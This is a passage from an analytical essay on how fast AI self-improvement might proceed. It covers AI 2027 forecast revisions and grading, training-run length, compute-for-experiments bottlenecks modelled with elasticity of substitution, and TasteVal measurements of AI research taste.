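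In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change since that forecast to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, now based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range of ability on other tasks. This is an improvement because it replaces a guess about imaginary researchers with some historical data, but research taste may not develop like those other skills.

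The new model also includes growth in computing power, so the step can finish even when the taste loop fades. It therefore gives less probability to both very short and very long takeoffs. Taste alone accelerates progress in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and 17% of them have a loop at least as strong as the one in the *AI 2027* forecast.

In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy. According to a commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) who had discussed the model with the team, the median simulation took five years. Lifland's own median is two years, and his 80th percentile is about ten.

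Kokotajlo also came to think shorter takeoffs were more likely, and by February 2026 his median was about one year. He considered the model the best available, but he trusted it less for the takeoff's length than for its starting date. He expected little evidence about the length in the following year and thought that disputes over how to model it mattered more than any one number.

### Grading the scenario

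*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the story. With more data, they revised this to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures chosen.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research speed was well behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the story's start.

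At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in chips and research staff would push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The takeoff that takes OpenBrain a year in the story would then take a year and a half to two years, which is close to Lifland's own median. But every graded prediction concerns the period before automated coding, when the feedback that determines the takeoff's length had hardly begun. The grading is therefore good evidence about when the takeoff starts but much weaker evidence about how long it lasts.

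### Changing dates and a steadier length

Newspapers reported the December model as a delay to the end of humanity. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that its members had never been confident about 2027. Some articles had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one. The post also said that the takeoff's length matters at least as much as its starting date but gets far less attention.

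The medians for automated coding have moved back and forth. The April 2025 figures are for the slightly more demanding superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast moved later at the end of 2025, mostly because the model changed. The biggest change was that the new model had AI speeding up research less before it could fully automate coding. The old timelines model had a bug. It also left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the pace of research kept it doubled forever.

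In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

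In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently doubles coders' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that coding is automated when the total speed-up reaches twentyfold. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which made the team somewhat more confident, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

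The forecast date for automated coding is very sensitive to some assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and reports that changing one of them, which controls whether the growth of time horizons accelerates, can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

The estimated time between the milestones has changed much less. In April 2026, the median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the difference between them stayed roughly the same. But that difference isn't the median time between the milestones. In his AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates for the two were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was about fifteen months. A small chance of very long delays pushes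 the later date back without much changing the typical time between the milestones.

The date of automated coding has some effect on how long the step to superintelligence takes. When a commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* changed a setting that delayed automated coding, the step grew from 2.7 years to more than four. The modelers' main explanation was that chips and research staff would be growing more slowly by then. Lifland adds that automated coding in the near future would suggest that AI needs less computation and research than expected, which should shorten the rest of the step. Kokotajlo isn't sure that a later start means a slower takeoff. Companies might by then have accumulated so many chips that the first AI to cross the threshold could improve extremely fast, which is a version of Yudkowsky's hardware overhang.

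The August revision also changed how the length of the takeoff is calculated. Lifland and colleagues had previously let each software improvement take effect immediately. They now simulate the training run that a new model needs before it can use the improvement, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very short takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. All of these forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

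## How far the length of training runs sets the pace

A seed AI would not face the delay that Lifland and colleagues added to their model in August, because it could use each better method as soon as it had written it into its own code. When a researcher at an AI company finds a better network design or a better mix of training text, the current model's weights stay the same. The company has to train a new model to benefit, and until that run finishes, the AI systems doing its research are no better than before. For example, Google had to train its Transformers from scratch because an LSTM does different arithmetic with its weights, which makes them useless in a Transformer.

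Some improvements don't require a new training run. A more efficient way of running the same weights, for example, helps the same day. The length of training runs therefore limits the speed of the self-improvement step only to the extent that progress depends on new runs, and only while those runs stay long.

### How long runs last, and why

OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 15 days, Google trained PaLM (released in 2022) for 64, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 leading language models released since 2020. It lists times similar to GPT-4's for several of the largest runs that followed: 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but finished five days sooner because xAI had far more computing power to use at once. *gw's Shortform*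 (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs today.

Run length is therefore partly a choice, and Epoch AI has a theory of how long a run should be. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early to get more computing time or wait for better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on that date produces effective compute in proportion to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's original calculation counted only better chips and gave about three and a half years. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If training times keep growing, they will reach that length around May 2027.

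*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested an earlier version of this theory on past training runs. The runs' lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the theory's upper limits, but the data did not support its account of how researchers choose a length. The formula is therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on a run's length than for predicting it.

The longest worthwhile training run gets shorter as research speeds up. If software improved twice as fast as in Epoch AI's estimate, the limit would still be almost five months, so today's developers have no reason yet to make their runs shorter. If it improved ten times as fast, the limit would be about a month, and a company that trained for three months anyway would end up with less than half the effective compute it could have had by waiting two months and training for one. At the progress multiplier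 of 250 that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave their superintelligent researcher, the limit would be little more than a day.

### A fixed delay in the 1996 series

In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each doubling of the AIs' speed takes half as long as the one before. If each doubling also needs its own training run, and those runs always take three months, the first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *n*/4 years.

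| Doubling | Arrives after, in the original series | Arrives after, with a three-month run each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2.25 years |
| 3rd | 3.5 years | 4.25 years |
| 6th | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10th | 4 years | 6.5 years |
| 20th | 4 years | 9 years |

No doubling can take less than three months. After the sixth doubling, nearly all the time is spent on training, and speed grows about sixteenfold a year. This growth is steady and exponential, and unlike the original series, it never reaches infinite speed.

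One training run can include any number of improvements, though, so a company doesn't have to train once per doubling. When the AIs in the series think eight times as fast as people, they need three months to find the next doubling, which is as long as a run takes. At sixteen times human speed they find two doublings during a run, and at sixty-four times they find eight. If the company puts all of these into the next model, each model is a bigger jump than the last, and growth again becomes faster than exponential, with three months between jumps.

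OpenAI recently had a leap of this kind. According to gw, its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A base model is what pre-training produces, before any post-training. Saving up improvements slows the research, because the AIs find all of them at the old model's speed. But if the whole step takes four generations of model, and each has to do the research for the next, three-month training runs alone would take a year.

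### Davidson's two answers

Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines the problem with a short theoretical argument and then a spreadsheet. The two methods gave noticeably different answers.

The argument begins with the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. He estimated roughly five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the doubling-time rule, five corresponds to an *r* of 1.25. He then treated AI progress as a cycle of improving the software and retraining the model. To run the cycle twice as fast, a company has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software halve the time for the first step. The company can halve the time for the second by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train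 an equally able model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining adds one to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, whatever that number was originally. Progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates, only more slowly. The extra doubling matters most in the fastest scenarios. If the pace would have doubled with every doubling of software, it now doubles with every two. That scenario was already extreme, because under the doubling-time rule it requires that improvements never get harder to find.

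Davidson's simplifications push his estimate in opposite directions. He assumed that the company stops improving software while it trains, which exaggerates the delay because the research would continue. He also assumed that a smaller training job would still spread well across all the company's chips. If it didn't, he thought retraining could slow the explosion much more.

The spreadsheet models one company from the day it finishes a 100-day training run that produces AI able to do all its research. If the whole training cluster went into research, software would at first double in about a month, roughly ten times faster than in 2025. One version assumes this, and that every better algorithm helps immediately. In the other, half the chips are used to search for better algorithms and half keep training the AI, whose productivity rises in step with the total effective compute it has received.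 Davidson counted the months until ability becomes infinite, which is only a convenient endpoint. He then repeated the calculation with a first run of 30 days.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months after a 30-day first run | Months after a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

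The explosion takes about three times as long after a 100-day run and about twice as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concluded that, unless the parameters were very extreme, it would last more than ten months after a 100-day run and more than seven months after a 30-day run. The bottom row is extreme in two respects, since he also assumed that software would double in half a month at the start.

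The long first run slows progress because the model has already had so much training that new training adds relatively little at first. After 60 days, the algorithms are four times as efficient, but the model's total effective compute is only 1.6 times what it was at the start. It reaches 2.5 times the starting amount after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days.

The two methods disagree because they start from different situations. The theoretical argument assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research gets faster, so the runs are already short by the time software progress is ten times faster. The spreadsheet combines research that is ten times faster with the long runs of 2025. It therefore fits a sudden arrival of full automation of AI research, while the argument fits a gradual one. Davidson's 30-day results support this explanation, since they are closer to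 the theoretical answer.

Epoch AI's ceiling is also about a month at that pace, so a company with time to adjust would probably start nearer the 30-day column than the 100-day one. Companies have already automated part of their research, which makes the gradual case more likely. But training runs have not started getting shorter, so a jump to full automation within the next few months could still come while a developer is in the middle of a three-month run.

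### Shorter runs

Developers can use an efficiency gain to train a better model or to finish training sooner. Magic, a company that wants to automate AI research, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, with about a fiftieth of the computation. On the same chips, a saving of that size would cut a three-month run to about two days. Magic then used ten times as much computation and got a better model than any open one it tested against.

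This shows that pre-training efficiency could still improve a lot, though the comparison is with open models. The leading companies keep their methods secret and may already have made many of the same gains, in which case their runs have less room to improve.

More chips also shorten a run, as with Grok 3. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, the extra chips have to come from other work. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research computation goes on experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never releases. A company could move some of that computing power to the final run and finish sooner, but it would then be slower to find the improvements for the next one.

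### Training the same model further

A company can also keep the same base model and add more post-training. This is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for eighteen months all its gains came from post-training. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* likewise concludes that most of the company's models are modifications of one another.

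The gains from reinforcement learning were large. Researchers grade a base model by its pretraining loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Epoch AI estimates that the industry's progress on that index became nearly twice as fast from April 2024, as companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell only slowly from 2022 until early 2026. OpenAI thus kept up with a faster field without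 a much better base model, which is the best evidence that progress can continue between full retrainings.

The gains may run out on an old base model. Epoch AI's table puts o3 at about 147 and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, at about 150, a small gain for seven months. One index can't settle this, and OpenAI may have put its effort into making the later models cheaper. But it did go back to pre-training. gw infers that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, about the time it takes to prepare and carry out a three- to four-month run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

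The same trade-off came up when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that such a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. The first run after the limit rose would then include all the research they had saved up, as Spud did.

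### Improving the software around the model

The no-retraining case in Davidson's spreadsheet covers improvements that need no new weights, such as better prompts, better tools, programs that let a model work through a long task in many steps, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on less hardware. A company can deploy such a change within hours.

Most of these changes make the existing workforce larger or faster, and some let it finish tasks it used to fail, but none teaches the model anything that isn't already in its weights. If new software let a company run a hundred times as many copies on the same chips, research would go only about four times faster under the parallel penalty that Davidson and Houlden thought most likely. Davidson still thought that large gains of this kind, together with further training, could allow a very fast step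 without any full retraining.

### The model that never finishes learning

The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on further training. In January 2027, the company OpenBrain is training its model Agent-2 almost continuously, updating the weights each day with data that the previous day's version produced. By March, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies are generating training data and two more are updating the weights. In June, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, but its computing power is growing at only the normal rate. It decides against new giant training runs and puts its computing power into near-continuous reinforcement learning.

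Daily updates shorten the wait for a training run to end from months to a day. If each doubling in the 1996 series needed one day of training, the tenth would arrive only ten days late. But the model still needs the computation, and a day of training on the same chips adds only about 1% to what it got from a 100-day run, unless the algorithms have improved a great deal since. In Davidson's spreadsheet, the company also trains its model without a break, and the explosion still takes two or three times as long as it does when every improvement helps immediately.

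Daily updates also keep the same network. They can teach it new skills, but a design with a different number of weights or different arithmetic needs a new run, or at least a long period of extra training. The story skips over this in March 2027, when OpenBrain invents a way for its model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of text and has a new system that uses it, Agent-3, working the same month. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise assumed in their forecast that a company can use a better algorithm to train better AI almost immediately. That training still takes time to finish, and the AI Futures Project later corrected the assumption by simulating training runs.

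### Whether a step of hours is still possible

Present-day models could not go from human level to far beyond it within hours. Teaching a model in one hour what it learned in a 100-day run, on the same chips, would require training algorithms 2,400 times as efficient. Software that changes only how the model runs could spread to every copy within hours, but it would mostly add workers of the same ability.

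A step that takes only hours would need a different kind of system. One possibility is a system whose abilities lie mainly in code that it understands, as Yudkowsky imagined. Another is a network that understands its own weights well enough to edit them directly, though nobody can yet read a large network's weights well enough to do this. A third is a network that learns with far less computation. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a person learns a profession with one ten-thousandth of the computation used to train the first AI that can automate research. A company that trained such an AI in 100 days could do a training run with the person's amount of computation in about 14 minutes.

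Physics seems to allow that kind of efficiency, but someone has to find the algorithms first, and the search would start while runs still take weeks or months. If the gap closes gradually, most of the step is over before training takes minutes, and only the last few doublings can happen within hours. The whole step can take hours only if one discovery closes most of the gap at once, as in Byrnes's account of a small team whose program needs very little computing power. A large company that made such a discovery would already own ten thousand times as many chips as its next model needed.

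## How far computing power for experiments sets the pace

Better algorithms can shorten training, but researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works without training a model with it. Even ideas that work separately may save less when combined. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation several improvements on the LSTM saved, including the switch to the Transformer. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to a factor of 21.7, but a network that combined all the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9. So an AI that could quickly think of many good ideas would still need computing power to find out which ones to keep.

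Companies also need those chips to train final models, serve customers and run the AI systems that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training outside the final runs. If AI research were fully automated, a company would have to choose between running more AI researchers and giving them more experiments. Outsiders don't know how companies divide their chips between the two today, because none has published how much computing it uses to run AI for research.

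### What more labour can do with the same chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. For AI research, the inputs are labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*K*), and a common form is:

research output = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. When *σ* is above 1, the two are substitutes, and research output can grow without limit as labour grows. When it is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

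Suppose automation multiplies labour by 1,000 while experiment compute stays the same, and the two have equal weight. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output rises by a factor of 1,000^½, or about 32. At an elasticity of one half, *ρ* is −1, and output rises by a factor of 1/(½ + ½ × 1/1,000), or just under 2. At an elasticity of zero, neither input can replace the other, so output doesn't rise, just as a bakery with one full oven bakes no more bread when it hires more bakers.

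The last column of the table shows how long a company would need to make six years' worth of software progress, equivalent to three years of overall progress. The calculation assumes that software improves exactly as fast as research output rises, and it ignores training runs and the parallel penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Time for six years of software progress with 1,000 times the labour |
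|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | About a week |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 32 times | Just over two months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 3 years |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | 6 years |

At an elasticity of one half, ten times the labour brings most of the possible gain, and a further hundredfold increase adds little. The gain also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of one tenth instead of one half, the ceiling at this elasticity would be tenfold instead of twofold. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input would raise output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third for labour, the Cobb-Douglas gain from a thousandfold increase in labour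 falls from 32 times to 10.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought started from a fifteenfold speed-up with 900 times the labour. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one half, a gain that large requires compute to have a weight of less than about one fifteenth.

Whether progress can keep accelerating also depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, the usual condition for acceleration. If it is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and the two inputs have equal weights, an *r* measured while labour and chips were growing together has to be above 2, because labour has only half the weight. If the elasticity is below 1, research output levels off no matter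 how many AI researchers there are. Software progress can then accelerate only if each improvement makes the next ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, were also the first to estimate the elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, then it can probably substitute for labour quite well.

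They did respond that way, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But this estimate treats every unit of computation as equally useful for research, whatever the size of the company's models. Whitfill and Wu thought experiments might have to grow as models grow, so they made a second estimate in which the input to research is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. That elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

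An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation halves, wages don't change, and a company starts using eight times as much computation per researcher. Use has doubled three times for one halving of price, which implies an elasticity of 3. Now suppose the company's leading model also takes eight times as much computation to train. Each full-size experiment has become four times as expensive, but the company runs as many of them per researcher as before. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity is 0.

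The result therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, cheaper chips have let them run many more experiments, and a large automated workforce could make good use of a fixed stock of chips. If they need runs near the size of the leading model, experiments have become more expensive, and extra workers would mostly wait for them. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. They have better data for the one based on raw computation, but they point out that if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer.

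The data can't settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently. An error in the assumed ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. It would matter most for the near-zero estimate, because a fixed ratio means that each company's number of full-size experiments never changed. Research compute then drops out of the calculation, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices and the size of training runs.

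Most of the robustness checks left the two estimates far apart. Using only data from DeepMind, for which the wage figures are best, gave elasticities of 2.30 and −0.01. But a different way of calculating chip prices lowered the higher estimate to 0.89, which makes compute and labour weak complements instead of substitutes. Even at 0.89, with equal weights on compute and labour, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would raise output about sixteenfold.

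Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Using AI labour in place of people would make these trials cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

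Recent events have weakened the extreme result, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in training compute didn't speed up while AI was helping Anthropic to roughly double its pace of progress. This doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The table gives a ceiling of about twofold at an elasticity of one half, so if Anthropic's progress speeds up much more without faster growth in experiment compute, that elasticity will start to look wrong as well.

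A shortage of compute for experiments would also lower some estimates of the chance of a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's figure of 49%, for example, covers only whether AI can replace people's thinking in research.

### Algorithms that need scale

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage over an older one changes with the amount of computation used in training. For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues measured that lead in small networks and extended the trend to estimate a factor of about 77 for the large training runs of 2017.

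Most other improvements they tested, such as better ways of telling the network where each word stands in a sentence, helped about equally at every size and together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, came from two scale-dependent changes: the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger networks, and DeepMind replaced it in 2022 with one that increases network size and training text equally. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules perform about equally well in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one is at least ten times as efficient at the size of today's largest runs.

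A researcher limited to runs of 10^20 FLOP would have had no reason to prefer the newer rule. Small runs can also make an idea look better than it is. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering poor text out of the training data helps when training uses little computation and hurts when it uses a lot.

Some of the best ideas look unremarkable in small tests, which is a problem for a large automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers, each gets a thousandth as much experiment compute. They can all run small tests and risk missing some of those ideas, or pool the chips for a few large tests and leave most of the workforce with no experiments to run.

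Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress with fixed chips. Forethought uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to compare algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 under growing and constant training compute. As training runs grew, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every thirteen months, and most of that gain came from the Transformer. Chan and colleagues add that estimates of *r* come from years of rapid growth in chips, so the true value for a company with fixed chips may be lower.

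Forethought also argues, in the other direction, that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. A company that stopped adding chips when it had enough for runs of 10^32 FLOP might then find many improvements that don't help at 10^27. If so, self-improvement that started after a long build-up of chips could go further and faster, because there would be more improvements to find. Neither argument is well tested. The largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and their figures for large runs are extrapolations. They also acknowledge that developers have put much more work into scaling up Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have done better.

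### Cheaper experiments

Instead of testing every idea at full size, researchers can train networks of several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Chan and colleagues argue that extrapolation from very small runs already works and that more research could improve it. But one of their two examples is OpenAI's 2020 rule, which later researchers found to be wrong partly because it came from runs that were too small. The other is DeepMind's correction of that rule. Together, the examples show that the method can work but also that it misled the field for two years.

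Whitfill and Wu show why a fixed amount of skill at extrapolation wouldn't let labour replace compute if research needs experiments that grow with the leading model. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size as from a full-size one, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but adding workers still doesn't raise that number. The AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn as much from ever smaller tests.

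More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves either. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, experiments need less computation, but the company can also train a better leading model with the same chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take very little computation to test, such as faster code for running a model. But these gains can run out quickly. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. And if training consists of two necessary processes that each take half the computation, making one of them a thousand times more efficient only roughly halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI may cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates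 for a while and then slows because of the parts that AI can't improve.

### Better-chosen experiments

A company can also learn more from each experiment by choosing its experiments better. If better research taste lets it learn as much from one experiment as it used to learn from two, it has in effect doubled its experiment compute. In the production function, that doubles research output even at an elasticity of zero, where a thousand extra workers without the better taste would add nothing.

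*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly. It uses eight open-ended research tasks, kept secret so that no model could have seen them in training. In a published example, the task is to choose the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) for training a small language model from a pool of five billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. In each test, an AI model acting as the researcher designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, runs the experiments. The researcher can use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours.

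Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and the same budget, but couldn't use AI to plan or interpret their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

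Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So recent models have become much quicker at matching the experts, but their lead over the experts at the end of the budget is growing far more slowly.

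The tests also provide some evidence that extra thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 used its computing more efficiently when Jaffe and Sherburn let it reason for longer. In one version, they made it keep thinking while it waited for results, and it began to write down predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as before, though the difference could be due to chance. A researcher that could predict a result reliably wouldn't need to run the experiment. Models asked to predict scores from descriptions of experiments have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

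When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, improving research taste was enough to make progress accelerate without more chips in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that the three-month trend continues and that the kinds of taste they didn't test improve just as quickly.

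The tasks came with a problem already chosen, so they didn't test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of research taste. They also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. The sample was too small to be sure of this, and the experts didn't attempt the harder version. Unlike the best experts, the models seldom repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance.

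None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is little evidence about whether people are more inventive, but it does mean the test measures skill at combining and adjusting known methods. The test also leaves out large experiments and those that run side by side on many chips. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so the 40-hour budget comes to roughly 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs. At that size, DeepMind's 2022 rule had no clear advantage over the one it replaced, and a researcher with excellent taste on these tasks might well have passed it over.

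## How far insight, thinking speed and parallel copies set the pace

An AI that chooses its experiments well, a skill *TasteVal* measures, gets more progress from the same chips. A company can also speed up research by running AIs that think faster, or by running more of them. Yudkowsky's seed AI is a single program, so it relies on better ideas and faster thinking. The automated laboratory relies mostly on speed and the number of copies, although in the AI Futures Model the fastest takeoffs come from better research taste.

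### What more copies add

Models of research represent the parallel penalty by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. At an exponent of 0.5, 30,000 copies achieve as much as about 173 researchers would with no parallel penalty. At 0.6, the middle value implied by Davidson and Houlden's simulation, they achieve as much as about 490.

The penalty also applies to the people the copies replace. At an exponent of 0.5, a human staff of 1,000 counts as about 32, so replacing them with 30,000 equally able copies makes research 5.5 times as fast, not 30 times. The exponent may be different for AI. Copies of one model can read each other's notes immediately, but they may have the same ideas, and Lambert expects them to duplicate more work as their numbers grow.

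Greenblatt's estimate includes all three kinds of extra thought. In it, 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times, so the total amount of thinking rises 4,000-fold. But with an exponent of 0.5 on the number of copies, a thousand times as many copies count as only 32 times as many. Together with the fourfold gain in speed, this raises effective labour about 126-fold. If experiment compute stays fixed and has the same weight as labour, research speeds up by the square root of 126, or about 11 times.

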